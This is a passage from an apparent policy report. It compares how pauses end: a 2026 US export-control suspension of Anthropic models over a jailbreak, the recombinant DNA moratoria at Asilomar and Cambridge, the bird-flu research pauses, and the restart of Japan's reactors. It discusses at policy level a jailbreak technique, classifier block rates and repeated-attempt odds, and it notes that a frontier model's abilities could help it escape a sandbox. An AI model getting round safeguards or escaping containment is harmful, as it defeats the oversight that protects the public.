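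The legal basis for such broad controls is doubtful. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using the second provision to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

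It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Users of a hosted model receive its answers, not its weights. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access might then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing compiled software is not a controlled release despite that risk, it is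 hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a chatbot one. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the department and thinks that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled information. But a ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

### The evidence that ended the suspension

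Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the Amazon technique. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old classifier did. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Blocking 99% of attempts is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and its monitoring may well detect the blocked attempts. The risk from this technique could therefore be small, but the 99% figure covers only this technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others.

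Anthropic also reports that researchers from CAISI, the department's centre for testing AI models, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, CAISI's opinion is at least as much a reason not to have imposed the order as a reason to lift it.

The same is true of Anthropic's other finding, that all eight of the other models it tested, including its own small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the Amazon exploit demonstration. If this is correct, the suspension did not keep anything in the Amazon report from an attacker with access to any of those models. The finding does not show that the new classifier was good enough.

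Anthropic also made four commitments. It would give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. Most of these commitments concern future models. Early access to the next Claude may be a good idea, but it doesn't make Fable 5 safer. A certifier who accepts it as a reason for approval is partly bargaining with the company.

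In the department's short explanation, Lutnick cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

### Who decided, and whom they heard

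Lutnick signed the order, but he may not have been the most influential person involved. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. By this account, Wiles and Bessent pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to the models.

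According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. Transformer's sources, however, suggest that CAISI tested the model but had little influence on the outcome. Both accounts could be true if CAISI measured the risk and others decided how to respond. Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licences, but he said that "is informed" letters do not need their approval.

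The department published no criteria for lifting the order. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking what would lead him to rescind the order, on what timetable, and "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored". They asked for a reply by 26 June. That day Lutnick told Anthropic that appropriate safeguards were in place for the approved users, but he did not publicly explain how he had judged the safeguards.

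Outsiders had no formal part in the process. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions, but officials had no duty to answer. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the requirement. The other option was to sue, as Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, did on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, much sooner than most courts would decide such a case.

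### What CAISI can and cannot do

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and these agreements also allow tests in classified settings. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often removed safeguards so that its staff could see what a model was capable of.

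CAISI cannot demand a model from a company, forbid its release or order the company to stop. No one in government or industry is legally required to follow its advice. In June the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, had the power to stop Anthropic, and CAISI had no vote on when to lift the order. In this report's terms, CAISI was an advisory body, one that gives an opinion but does not make the decision.

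CAISI is also not independent of the people it advises. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The public therefore knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly six times as much funding, but it cannot block a release either.

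No statute sets out CAISI's duties either, although a bill before the House would change that. The department has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include safety testing and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said that officials at the centre had been reporting informally to a White House office at the administration's request. PBS News calls the centre an independent division of the department, but it is unclear how it is independent.

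### Improvisation, bargaining and politics

Ten days before the department's order, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that called for a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The department then unexpectedly used a compulsory power. Johnson reports in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, called this "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

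Private bargaining also gave Anthropic reasons to agree that had little to do with safety. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. Other developers responded to the dispute. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had approved, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route.

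The suspicion of political control is harder to settle. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This does not prove that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, but because the department had no published criteria, it could not show that it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

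The first defence is speed, since the letter took both models offline within hours. A public rulemaking would have taken months, which would have made it useless if the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks claimed. The fast shutdown also did harm, because the National Security Agency and many companies that defend networks lost access. As with OpenAI's pauses, the need for speed justifies stopping quickly much better than it justifies making the decision to restart in private.

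Officials may also know things they cannot publish. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions unconfirmed reports that officials feared a China-linked group would reach Mythos through the jailbreak. No company board or outside auditor could easily check that. Still, the technical evidence in dispute came from Amazon, not from intelligence agencies, and the four House members had told Lutnick they would welcome a classified meeting if necessary. Secret evidence should still be reviewed, by people with security clearance.

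Democratic accountability is perhaps the strongest part of the defence. Lutnick serves an elected president and Kessler had to answer hostile questions in Congress, whereas nobody elected the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI. But Congress questioned Kessler only after the order had ended, and it is hard to hold an official to account for a judgement when he has not said what standard he applied.

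### What carries over to a pause in training

Export control would be a poor tool for pausing training. On any ordinary reading of the law, a company that trains a model in an American data centre with American staff exports nothing. The deemed-export rule could keep foreign researchers away from the model, which would hamper the work without stopping it. Rozenshtein warns that the rule might also shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

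The evidence for ending a training pause would also be different. CAISI could test a finished model against a known jailbreak before and after the repair, which nobody can do for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

When Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for approved users on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list at any time and to reconsider the licence rules if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This approach transfers well to a training pause. Permission to resume could also begin with a limited run, and the certifier could remain free to withdraw it.

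A training pause would differ most in who puts pressure on the certifier. Within two weeks of the June order, security experts, members of Congress and a paying customer had challenged it, because people had lost models they were using. Nobody outside the company uses a model that does not exist yet, so the certifier would hear mostly from the developer unless the rules required it to consult someone else.

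## Two research pauses in biology and the bodies that ended them

Molecular biologists stopped some of their genetic experiments in 1974, and influenza researchers stopped some work on bird flu in 2012. In both cases the scientists themselves decided when to restart, and a public authority then revisited that decision. In 1976 a city council made Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) delay some genetic experiments until a board of local residents had reported. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld funding from experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous.

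### Asilomar

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces from the genes of different organisms and joining them. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA copies it whenever it divides, and may make the protein that the DNA codes for.

The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which caused worry because it lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to work with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A microbiologist telephoned to warn him against putting such genes into *E. coli*, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson led the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote its rules for this research, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

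By 1973 a newly isolated enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The academy turned to Paul Berg, who chose six colleagues and met with them for one day in April 1974. In July they asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would either give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

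Scientists were to hold off until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Berg's group also asked for an international meeting in early 1975 to discuss what to do next. The criteria were loose, but the scientists at least had a place and a date for applying them, which the Future of Life Institute's letter on AI lacked half a century later.

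About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg made the final decisions on whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, reminded the scientists that if they could not agree, they had no one else to turn to.

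The scientists could not settle how dangerous the work was because they had stopped the experiments that might have shown them. One working group proposed an elaborate set of restrictions. James Watson, who had signed the call for the moratorium, demanded that it end without restrictions, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

Containment allowed researchers to begin work while the hazard was still uncertain. Laboratories already used physical barriers against dangerous germs. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, also pressed for biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could then match the strength of the containment to their best guess at the hazard.

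On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what a court might do to a scientist whose organism escaped. One of them suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up drafting a statement, and the next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's proposition: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Berg later asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Stanley Cohen. Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

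The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) called for stricter containment for riskier experiments and advised against some experiments for the time being. The day after the conference, before that version was published, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

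On 23 June 1976, NIH released full guidelines that ranked physical containment from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, and also set levels of biological containment. The guidelines bound researchers through their grants, so a company that took no federal money could ignore them. The advisory committee consisted mainly of biomedical researchers, according to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), a history of the debate in the Boston area.

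Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, credits the success of the Asilomar ban to a two-step containment strategy and argues that scientists cannot transfer it to human genome editing. Perhaps only half of the strategy transfers to AI. The sandboxes that OpenAI strengthened in August 2026 are roughly comparable to a P3 laboratory. But Brenner's weakened bacteria have no obvious counterpart, because the abilities that make a frontier model useful are largely those that would help it escape.

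### Cambridge stops the work again

In February 1976, Harvard advertised a public meeting about the building work for a P3 laboratory it wanted. The notice ran in the classified section of a local newspaper and did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people attended the meeting. Several of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. In June, an article about the biologists' dispute reached him.

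The city council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines. Vellucci asked why such experiments should not be done in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area instead of a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities. At a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to the *Current Opinion* of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had helped raise the alarm. The council relied on its ordinary public health powers, which it would also use against a nuisance or a source of filth.

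It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In the letter announcing the board's members (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens would have become a contest to win over the neutral members. He decided against a board of biologists because a dispute among biologists had brought the question to the council, and he doubted he could find any who had not already made up their minds.

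So he appointed nine residents, none of them a research biologist:

- the city's health commissioner, as chairman;
- a businessman and former mayor, Daniel Hayes;
- a former city councillor who had chaired the council's health committee;
- a physician who specialised in infectious diseases;
- a public health nurse and social worker;
- a structural engineer;
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors;
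- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee;
- Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University.

Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, so the panel was not quite the group of blank slates that the letter promised. It also had some medical knowledge. By January Hayes was chairing a board of eight, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper.

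Sullivan asked the members only whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. They could hire consultants if he approved, and could ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety committee reports. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and operated like a jury, hearing both sides. Scheffler reports that they wanted proof that the work was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt", nearly the wording the Future of Life Institute used for AI in 2023.

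No one in 1976 could have supplied such proof in the literal sense, and the board instead looked for precautions that would make the remaining doubt tolerable. In its report of 21 December, it recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The most important was that every P3 experiment use bacteria of at least the EK2 grade, a weakened strain that rarely survives outside the laboratory. Hayes said the members expected NIH to move some experiments down from P4 to P3 and wanted one more safeguard in place when it did.

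People on both sides of the debate welcomed the recommendation. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed, though he thought the conditions strict enough for P4 work. Vellucci wanted another 90 days but got 30. According to The Economist's *One city’s concern*, the citizens' review delayed the universities by seven months in all.

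### What the city enacted

The council adopted the board's conditions on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required each institution to write a safety manual, train its staff, test its organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether the organisms were living in its workers' intestines. Each institution also had to report unusual illnesses among those workers to the city. Its internal safety committee had to include a technician and an outsider approved by the city's health board. The ordinance banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment.

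A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

Cambridge bound itself to follow the NIH guidelines as NIH amended them, so stricter federal rules took effect there automatically. But if NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, researchers in Cambridge needed the committee's approval before they could use the lower level. This protects against a certifier that loosens its standards gradually, and it could work for AI. A legislature could adopt an industry standard for safe training and require a public body to approve every relaxation of it.

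Many scientists resented the result. Baltimore, then at MIT, complained to its provost that Cambridge forbade work that NIH allowed: "We need to be cloning now." Walter Gilbert of Harvard took a set of cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared the city's rules would delay him. Others objected on principle. *Who Decides Who Decides?*, a contribution to the 1977 debate, presents the belief that people outside a researcher's peer community should not constrain inquiry, and warns that giving way to citizens over recombinant DNA would probably set a precedent.

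Public opinion was more favorable. *A Controversy On Tape* quotes Rae Goodell as writing that people largely considered the process democratic and the outcome reasonable.

In 1980 Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, chose Cambridge for its American site even though one of its investors had warned it about the city's committee. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers noted that Cambridge had already been through its dispute over the research, while the neighbouring cities were still uncertain. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, ran into that uncertainty when it tried to set up in Somerville, which had no rules. It met 200 worried residents and a board of aldermen that seemed ready to ban the work.

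Biogen willingly accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it refused a full permit review every year because the city could then have withdrawn the permit for a plant that had cost millions. The revised ordinance of 1981 replaced that review with an annual inspection. The industry flourished, and Feldman and Lowe argue in *Consensus from Controversy* (2008) that the strictest biosafety ordinance in the country helped keep it in the city.

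AI developers may not behave like Biogen, which had reason to stay near MIT. A computing cluster can be built elsewhere, and some Californian biotechnology firms with less reason to stay did move to avoid local rules. But Biogen's bargain suggests that a developer might accept strict conditions and inspections from an outside certifier if it knew that a permission, once given, would stand unless something went wrong.

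### Bird flu, from 60 days to a year

The next pause followed experiments on H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, showed that they had made forms of the virus that could spread between ferrets through the air. Researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for people because the two catch influenza in similar ways. In nature H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another.

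In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the methods. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days to give governments and the public time to discuss it.

The advisory board reversed itself in March after seeing revised versions of the papers, and both were published by June. But governments had still not agreed on which laboratories were safe enough for the work, so the researchers extended the pause beyond sixty days without setting a new end date. They declared it over on their own authority on 23 January 2013, a year and three days after it started.

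The researchers did not all restart at the same time. They wrote that scientists should resume only where the authorities had settled the conditions for the work. This excluded the United States and laboratories abroad that relied on US funding for the work. The US health department published its conditions the next month. Among other things, a proposal had to address an important public health question that no safer method could answer.

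This was a partial departure from Asilomar. The researchers decided when their joint pledge ended, but left each government to decide whether work could begin in its country. The weakness is that a laboratory under a quick or lenient government gets a head start. Among AI developers that could break the pause, whereas among influenza researchers it means someone loses a publication.

### Three years without funding

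In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had sent out a mild influenza virus contaminated with H5N1. Someone also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue.

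This time the government planned the deliberation at the start. The biosecurity board would advise, the National Academies would hold public meetings, and NIH commissioned a risk-benefit study from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. The study ran to more than a thousand pages. Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones and did not try to estimate the absolute likelihood of an accident, because laboratories had kept poor records of their mistakes.

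How much that gap mattered is clear from an argument that took place alongside it. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers who wanted a moratorium, started from past infections in American high-containment laboratories, about two for every thousand laboratory-years. They then assumed that an infection with a transmissible flu virus had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely:

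0.2% × 5% = 0.01%, and 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

Lipsitch and Inglesby thus estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier recalculated the risk using the precautions in his own laboratory and got less than one escape in 33 billion years. Even the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is more than three million times higher. Fouchier's number is hard to take seriously, because he multiplied many small probabilities as though they were independent, when a single careless or dishonest worker can defeat several precautions at once. But an industry average may overstate the risk at a good laboratory. A certifier who has to choose between such estimates will probably do better to ask which precautions have been tested than to rely on either number.

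The biosecurity board concluded in May 2016 that most gain-of-function research needed no new oversight, but that the government should look closely at a small subset likely to yield a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The health department turned this advice into a review framework, which it published on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

Under the framework, NIH staff identified proposals that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen and sent them to a health department committee. The committee weighed the benefits and risks and made a recommendation, and NIH made the final funding decision. In its first five years the committee reviewed three projects. It approved two, from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, in 2018, and the public learned of this in February 2019 from a journalist at *Science*. The department did not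 publish the committee's membership or its reasoning.

There may have been only three projects because few scientists wanted to do such work, or because NIH staff referred few proposals. Outsiders could not tell which, because nobody published the proposals that staff decided not to refer. The same problem would arise with AI if developers chose which training runs to submit to a certifier.

In 2024 the White House announced a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended funding for such research in the United States at least until the White House had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days. NIH told its grant holders to identify any of their projects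 that fitted the definition, and by July it had suspended dozens, including tuberculosis studies that many researchers did not think dangerous. The White House missed the September 2025 deadline for the new policy.

The drafters had made the end of the pause depend on a document, and the officials responsible for writing it lost nothing by being late. The scientists in Cambridge had been luckier, because their moratorium expired on a fixed date unless the council voted to extend it. If the review ran late, the councillors had to vote for an extension to keep the moratorium in place.

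### Whether scientists should set their own terms

In an open letter that reached the Asilomar participants on the third morning, members of Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Two years later, *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) took up the same cause in the group's magazine.

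The complaint has merit. The scientists who wrote the terms were going to work under them, Berg chose who attended, and the programme covered hazards but not the technique's purposes or who would profit from it. The lawyers' evening suggests that the participants reached agreement partly because they feared outside control.

In the scientists' defence, they stopped before anyone had been hurt and before any politician had asked them to. Their terms were also strict, and NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, after further study had convinced most experts that the usual laboratory strain was very unlikely to become dangerous. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, because the meeting ended by lunch on the fourth day and could not also have settled the ethics of genetic engineering in that time.

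The Cambridge board's record does not fully support either side of the argument. Its members had no careers at stake, and they wrote that their mixed backgrounds had kept the "empathy factor", or worry about the universities losing money and staff, out of their deliberations. Yet they accepted most of what the scientists had proposed. They also called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering beyond the scope of their charge, which shows that putting lay people on a board does not bring in social questions if its charge leaves them out.

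Who makes the decision affects which safety questions get asked. Asilomar had concentrated on organisms, while the Cambridge rules also gave technicians a place on safety committees and required employers to monitor workers' health. When the Cambridge board met again in 1980 to consider Biogen, it found that the wooden sewer pipes near the site were more than a century old and known to leak into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the drains, a condition that cost little to meet and that expertise in molecular biology would not have produced.

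### Whether the funder should judge

NIH funded recombinant DNA research and wrote the rules for it. Forty years later, it chose which virus experiments to send to its parent department for review and made the final decision on whether to fund them. Critics see a conflict of interest, because an agency that has backed a line of research for years would have to admit a mistake to stop it, and its scientific reputation depends on the results. Senator Rand Paul has proposed giving the decision to an independent board whose refusals would bind every federal agency that funds risky biology.

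The usual argument for letting the funder decide is that it has the experts and the leverage. NIH could impose the Asilomar terms within a day, without a new law, because it controlled the grants. An independent body also needs someone to maintain it. By 1979 Cambridge's Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that it could no longer lawfully act. The city council had also accidentally repealed the whole ordinance in 1978, which came to light only when Biogen wrote to ask about the rules.

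That is an argument for giving an independent body adequate staff and budget, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. NIH could have kept its experts and its grants while somebody else decided which proposals needed review and published the reasons. However, moving the decision further from the scientists is not enough by itself. In 2025 the decision went to the White House, which had no grants to defend, and the result was a vaguer definition of dangerous research and a missed deadline.

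The defence from leverage almost entirely fails for AI. NIH could stop a university laboratory by withholding a grant, but the leading AI developers train their models with private money. A government that wanted the final say over their pauses would need the power to forbid training. Unlike NIH, Cambridge had that kind of power, under its public health law.

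## Restarting Japan's nuclear reactors after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and 14 months later none was running. Parliament then replaced the regulator with a new one, which wrote stricter standards and has judged every restart since 2013 against them.

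Japan's reactors shut down one by one rather than under a single order. They have to shut for inspection about every 13 months, and as each one did, politicians and local governments refused to let it restart. Hamaoka, in an area where a very large earthquake is expected, closed at the government's request, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The last running reactor stopped in May 2012. A pause that begins this way has no criteria for resuming because no one wrote an order that could include them.

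Two reactors at Ōi restarted in July 2012, two months before the new regulator opened. The Journal of Regulation reports a suspicion that the prime minister, Yoshihiko Noda, wanted them running before a stricter body could object, but adds that the accusation may be unfounded. Both reactors had stopped again by late 2013, and Japan then went almost two years without nuclear power.

### Why Japan replaced its regulator

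People disagreed even about who should investigate the accident. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four inquiries, finds that those who set up each inquiry expected the other three to produce biased results. Parliament's inquiry, which reported in July 2012, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

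The old regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The inquiry found that regulators had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut all power at Fukushima Daiichi, but had not made TEPCO act. Years earlier, regulators had decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all power, and then asked the operators to write the justification. The inquiry called this regulatory capture and attributed it partly to the operators' greater expertise.

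### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012. Some local governments had made a new regulator a condition of any restart, according to Japan Today's *Law to create new nuclear regulatory agency enacted in Diet*. The founding act puts the NRA under the environment ministry but requires its chairman and four commissioners to exercise their authority independently (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012).

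The prime minister appoints the NRA's commissioners for five years with the consent of both houses of parliament. They cannot be working for a nuclear operator. To dismiss one for misconduct or incapacity, the prime minister must first hear the NRA's opinion and get both houses to agree. This protects them much more than CAISI's ousted director was protected. But commissioners can serve a second term, so those who want one have some reason to please the prime minister.

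The act also let the prime minister appoint the first commissioners without parliament's consent while the nuclear emergency lasted. Noda did so, and parliament approved them only in February 2013, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Diet approves personnel proposal for NRA* (2013). The next year the cabinet chose Satoru Tanaka, a professor with declared links to nuclear organisations. World Nuclear News' *First reshuffle at Japanese regulator* describes this choice as a break from the earlier approach. The act bars people who currently work in the industry, but not everyone who used to.

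Another provision stops staff from transferring to ministries that promote nuclear power. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's translation, the provision allowed exceptions for the first five years, and the act also calls for limits on later employment that might make the public doubt an official's fairness.

Staff can still move from regulated companies to the NRA. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, found staff on loan from these companies in the NRA's licensing departments. Its *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) concedes that they are a small share of the NRA's 1,064 employees and are not allowed to handle their own employer's business. The NRA needs people who understand reactors, and many of those people work for utilities.

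On funding, the act requires the government to do little more than secure money and keep separate accounts. In practice, the NRA's budget comes from general taxation and a tax on electricity sales. Because the tax applies to electricity from any source, the NRA loses no income when it keeps a reactor shut.

The NRA's independence was tested within months. In January 2013 a senior official, Tetsuo Nayuki, gave Japan Atomic Power a draft report on the geological faults under its Tsuruga plant, about a week before publication. The NRA removed him, according to The Japan Times' *Senior NRA official axed over data leak* (2013). He had met the company alone at what was supposed to be a courtesy call, so the NRA banned its staff from meeting operators alone, as Kyodo's *NRA to boost transparency after nuke industry contacts* (2013) reports.

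### From application to restart

The new standards took effect in July 2013. They require plants to prepare for stronger earthquakes and higher tsunamis than the old standards did, and to have equipment for accidents that overwhelm their normal defences. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a large TEPCO plant on the Sea of Japan, has a seawall reaching 15 metres above sea level, several backup power sources and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions.

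A utility that wants to restart a reactor applies to the NRA, which reviews its basic design, its detailed construction plan and its operating rules. Inspectors then check the finished work. Meanwhile, the utility seeks the consent of the prefecture's governor and the host town. No statute gives either a veto, but utilities have signed safety agreements with local governments and do not restart reactors without their approval.

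The Sendai plant, in the far south-west, was the first to restart. Its operator, Kyushu Electric, applied in July 2013, and the NRA approved the basic design in September 2014. The host city and the governor consented that autumn, and the first reactor restarted in August 2015.

By then, the national process had taken 53 months: 18 to open the regulator, 10 to bring in the standards, and 25 to review and restart the first reactor. The NRA had inherited most of its staff from the old agency and could draw on half a century of experience with reactors. A new AI regulator would have had neither advantage and could hardly have finished the same work within the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed.

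| Stage | Reactors |
|---|---|
| In service before the accident | 54 |
| Applications by the end of 2025, including two unfinished reactors | 27 |
| Basic design approved by the end of 2025 | 18 |
| Applications rejected by the end of 2025 | 1 |
| Applications withdrawn over misconduct, September 2026 | 2 |
| Restarted by September 2026 | 15 |

Sendai's review took 14 months, which was unusually quick. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's took about four years, Onagawa 2's six and Tomari 3's twelve. Not every restarted reactor is running at any given time. The Straits Times' *Japan’s top Chubu execs to resign, application to restart nuclear reactors withdrawn* reported that 11 were in operation in August 2026.

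The NRA also supervises the last steps of a restart. When TEPCO restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in January 2026, it had to fix a control-rod alarm and get the NRA's approval before withdrawing the rods. According to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026), TEPCO then planned to raise the output gradually, shut the reactor down once to look for damage, and begin commercial operation only after a final confirmation by the NRA.

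The standards allow some work to finish after the restart. Each plant must build a facility for surviving terrorist attacks and other severe incidents within five years of the NRA approving its construction plan. Kyushu Electric missed the deadline at Sendai and had to shut the first reactor again in March 2020, so the pause could come back. But in April 2026 the NRA approved a plan to count the five years from when the reactor begins operating, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026). A reactor could then run for up to five years without the facility, no matter when the NRA approved its construction plan.

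### Evidence from the applicant

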